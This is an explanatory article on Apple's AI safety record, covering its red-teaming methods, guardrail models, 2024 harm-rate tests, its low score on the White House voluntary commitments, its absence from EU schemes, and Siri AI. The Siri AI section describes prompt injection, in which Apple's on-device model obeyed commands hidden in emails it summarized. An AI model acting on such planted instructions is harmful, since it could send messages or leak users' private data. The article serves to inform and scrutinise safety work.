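Apple first filters profanity, pornography, spam and personal information out of the training text. It avoids filtering too much, because a model trained without insults would be bad at handling a message that contained one. Later, when developers train the model to follow instructions, they add examples of attempts to provoke bad answers. In 2024, these and other examples on safety or sensitive topics made up more than 10% of the data for that stage.

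Apple then has people attack the models, a practice called red teaming. Each tester gets a category of harm and a technique, such as persuasion, slang or deliberate typos, and writes a request meant to elicit that kind of content. If the model doesn't produce it, the tester can keep trying for a fixed number of turns, and then rates how harmful the output was. Apple used testers from inside and outside the company, as well as automated attacks. It made the testers' work voluntary and limited their weekly hours because the material can be distressing.

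When someone uses a finished feature, separate "guardrail models" check both the request and the response for potential harm. Cook never defined the guardrails he called for on television, but the guardrails in Apple's products are programs, and Apple decides what they should block.

### What the 2024 tests measured

For the July 2024 report, human graders judged several companies' models on more than a thousand prompts designed to provoke bad answers. They found violations in 7.5% of answers from Apple's on-device model and 6.3% from its larger server model. The rates were between 13.6% and 51.3% for the other small models and 28.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Cult of Mac called Apple's model "the safest by a huge margin".

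Apple wrote the safety policy, trained its models to follow it, and then used it to judge both its own and other companies' models. OpenAI had its own policy, so an answer it allowed on purpose could count as a violation in Apple's test. Apple did make the test harder for its own models by removing prompts that they had consistently handled well, but it did not disclose who employed the safety graders.

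Apple disclosed much more about the people who graded summaries. They were full-time employees with degrees in writing-related subjects, and they scored each summary on five qualities, including whether it stuck to the original text. A summary that did badly on any of the five counted as "poor". About 10% of Apple's notification summaries were poor, the lowest share among the four models tested.

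This result deserves more attention than the harm figures because false news alerts followed a few months later. It doesn't show how many false alerts Apple should have expected, since a summary could also be rated poor for bad grammar or a missing detail. But Apple knew before the release that about one notification summary in ten fell short of its own standard, and it had acknowledged in June that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance or other details". Under self-regulation, Apple could decide by itself that this was good enough to release.

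Apple has twice replaced the models that the 2024 figures describe, and its later accounts contain less that an outsider could check. In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple reorganized its list of harms from 12 categories with 51 subcategories into 6 with 58, including one for "Algorithmic Biases and Stereotypes". People inside and outside the company evaluated the models' safety, with help from automatic grading, but the paper's section on responsible AI gives no rate of harmful answers.

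In June 2026 Apple introduced the models it had built with Google and restated its four principles almost word for word. It added that native speakers refine its red teaming in each supported region. It also wrote that the new models "show significant progress" on responsible AI but gave no figure, though in the same announcement it did report a naturalness score of 4.15 out of 5 for a new synthetic voice. Apple promised updated evaluations in a technical report later that summer.

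Without published rates, outsiders can't tell whether Apple's work on stereotypes is succeeding unless they run their own tests, as AI Forensics did.

### The White House commitments

Apple was late to make commitments on AI to anyone outside the company. In July 2023, about six weeks after Cook's interview, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary AI commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined in September. Apple joined by itself on 26 July 2024.

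Apple had a reasonable excuse for the delay. The first version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then on the market, and Apple had not released a chatbot or anything like one. That excuse was weaker for the September version, which covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best. By the time Apple signed, it had announced Apple Intelligence and was about to release it. Engadget's *Apple agrees to stick by Biden administration's voluntary AI safeguards* suggested that the company might be hoping to avoid regulatory scrutiny.

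In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had made public by the end of 2024.

| What the company promised | Apple's points |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, from biological and cyber threats to risks to society | 0 of 3 |
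| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 1 of 4 |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 0 of 3 |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 0 of 2 |
| Mark AI-made sound and images so that people can identify them | 0 of 4 |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks, including bias | 1 of 7 |
| Research risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 2 of 4 |
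| Apply AI to major social problems, and educate workers and the public | 0 of 3 |

Apple scored lowest, with 4 points out of 30 (13.3%). The average was 53.3%, and OpenAI came first with 83.3%. Apple earned its points for describing what its models could do, publishing safety research, working on privacy and belonging to a US government consortium on AI safety.

Apple scored zero on the questions closest to Cook's two worries, bias and misinformation. Wang and colleagues found no Apple report on how its models affect fairness and bias. They also found no evidence that Apple was marking AI-made images, which would make fakes easier to recognize, although it had said it intended to label them in the files' metadata. Apple was the only company with image or audio models to score zero on marking.

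The comparison is hard on Apple in several ways. Apple had five months between signing and the cutoff, while every other company had at least 15. The researchers counted only public evidence, so a zero may mean that Apple did the work and kept quiet about it. Two of the zeros are also debatable:

- Apple had published its rates of harmful answers but got no point for reporting safety evaluations. The scorers apparently wanted tests for severe dangers such as biological weapons, since that was their reason for failing Cohere.
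- They wrote that Apple had not mentioned which risks its red teams covered. In fact Apple had explained that testers worked from its list of harms, and had named several of them, though not the national security threats in the White House text.

Companies that make no images or audio, however, automatically got all four points for marking. If Apple got the two disputed points and the four questions on marking were dropped for everyone, it would have 6 points out of 26 and still be narrowly last, because every other company would have at least 7.

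The bigger weakness was in the pledge itself, which Engadget noted was unenforceable and would expire once Congress passed laws on AI. Wang and colleagues criticized its vague wording and pointed out that nobody had set up a way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done. Apple could therefore score 13.3% and face no penalty. The pledge did at least give outsiders a list of actions to check, such as whether Apple marks its images. Apple's own principles, such as designing "with care", are much harder to check.

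Apple accepts more outside checking of its privacy promises than of its tests for bias and harmful answers. Its bug bounty, which pays researchers for finding security flaws, covers Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for a phone. Wang and colleagues found that the bounty did not cover the AI models. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) cites a June 2026 audit report by Ernst & Young on the controls over how Apple provisions the servers. Apple could arrange similar checks of its tests for bias and harmful answers. Privacy controls are easier to audit, because an auditor can check whether a control was in place, while people disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. But an auditor could at least confirm that Apple ran the tests it described and reported the results correctly.

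### Europe's voluntary schemes

Apple has not joined the two main European equivalents. In September 2024 more than 100 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the EU's AI Pact, but Apple did not. The signatories pledged to start applying the ideas of the AI Act before its duties took effect.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Apple was not listed, although Google, its partner on the current models, was.

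Following the code is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, and the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must still comply and show it by other means, so Apple's absence is not evidence that it breaks the rules or opposes them. But its absence fits poorly with Cook's claim on Dua Lipa's podcast that Apple was among the first to say regulation was needed, because signing would have been an easy way to support a law that already existed.

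### Siri AI

Apple's own precautions matter more with the new version of its voice assistant. Apple released Siri AI on 14 September 2026 (MacDailyNews, *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant*, 2026). The assistant can carry out tasks across several apps. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) explains that this requires deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years.

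A weakness that Apple found in 2024 could matter more in such an assistant. Apple's on-device model tended to obey instructions in the text it was supposed to summarize. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a command in an email, a technique called prompt injection. Apple responded by adding training examples in which the larger server model had summarized such texts correctly, and in 2025 it still listed prompt injection among the risks it was working to reduce. A successful attack on a summarizer produces a bad summary, but an attack on an assistant that can act in other apps might make it send a message or give away private information. Apple's newer models may no longer have this weakness, but published test results would be most useful for this kind of risk.

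Apple and European regulators have also been in dispute over the release of Siri AI in Europe. The dispute concerns competition law, so it provides little evidence of Apple's attitude to AI safety rules. Apple similarly delayed Apple Intelligence in the EU in 2024, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors.

### Cook in 2026

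Cook returned to *Good Morning America* on 17 March 2026, shortly before Apple's 50th anniversary. *Tim Cook talks Apple's 50th anniversary, future of AI and privacy* (Najib, Simon and Brady, 2026) reports that co-anchor Michael Strahan interviewed him at a school in Harlem. Cook called AI "so profound" and said it could be very positive. He added that technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and that the outcome is "in the hands of the user and the hands of the inventor".

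In June 2023, Cook spoke of bias and misinformation and asked for regulation as well as self-regulation. ABC's written account of his 2026 interview doesn't quote him on any of these. He still holds the inventor responsible, which is close to what he meant by companies regulating themselves. He told Lipa much the same in 2023, but mentioned only the "creator". In 2026 he added the user, but not lawmakers.

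This may mean less than it seems, because Roberts had asked Cook directly for his concerns and then brought up extinction, while the 2026 interview also covered music education, tariffs and Cook's future at Apple. Cook did raise one danger there, that people spend too much time scrolling on their phones, but it has little to do with generative AI. He was as detailed as ever on privacy, explaining how Apple handles requests on the device and sends only the harder ones to Private Cloud Compute.

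The new wording fits what Apple had done in the meantime, leaving readers to verify its news summaries. But users usually know much less than the inventor about how a system fails. They can check a summary against the article, but they have no practical way to discover that the model assigns professions by gender across thousands of messages.

Strahan also asked about criticism of Cook's dealings with President Trump, whose inauguration he had attended. Cook said that he engaged on "policy, not politics", and was pleased that the administration was accessible. He has continued his policy work, which includes child safety, since September, when he became executive chairman and John Ternus took over as chief executive. On AI, Wang and colleagues gave Apple no point for protecting children because they found no relevant evidence in its public documents up to the end of 2024.
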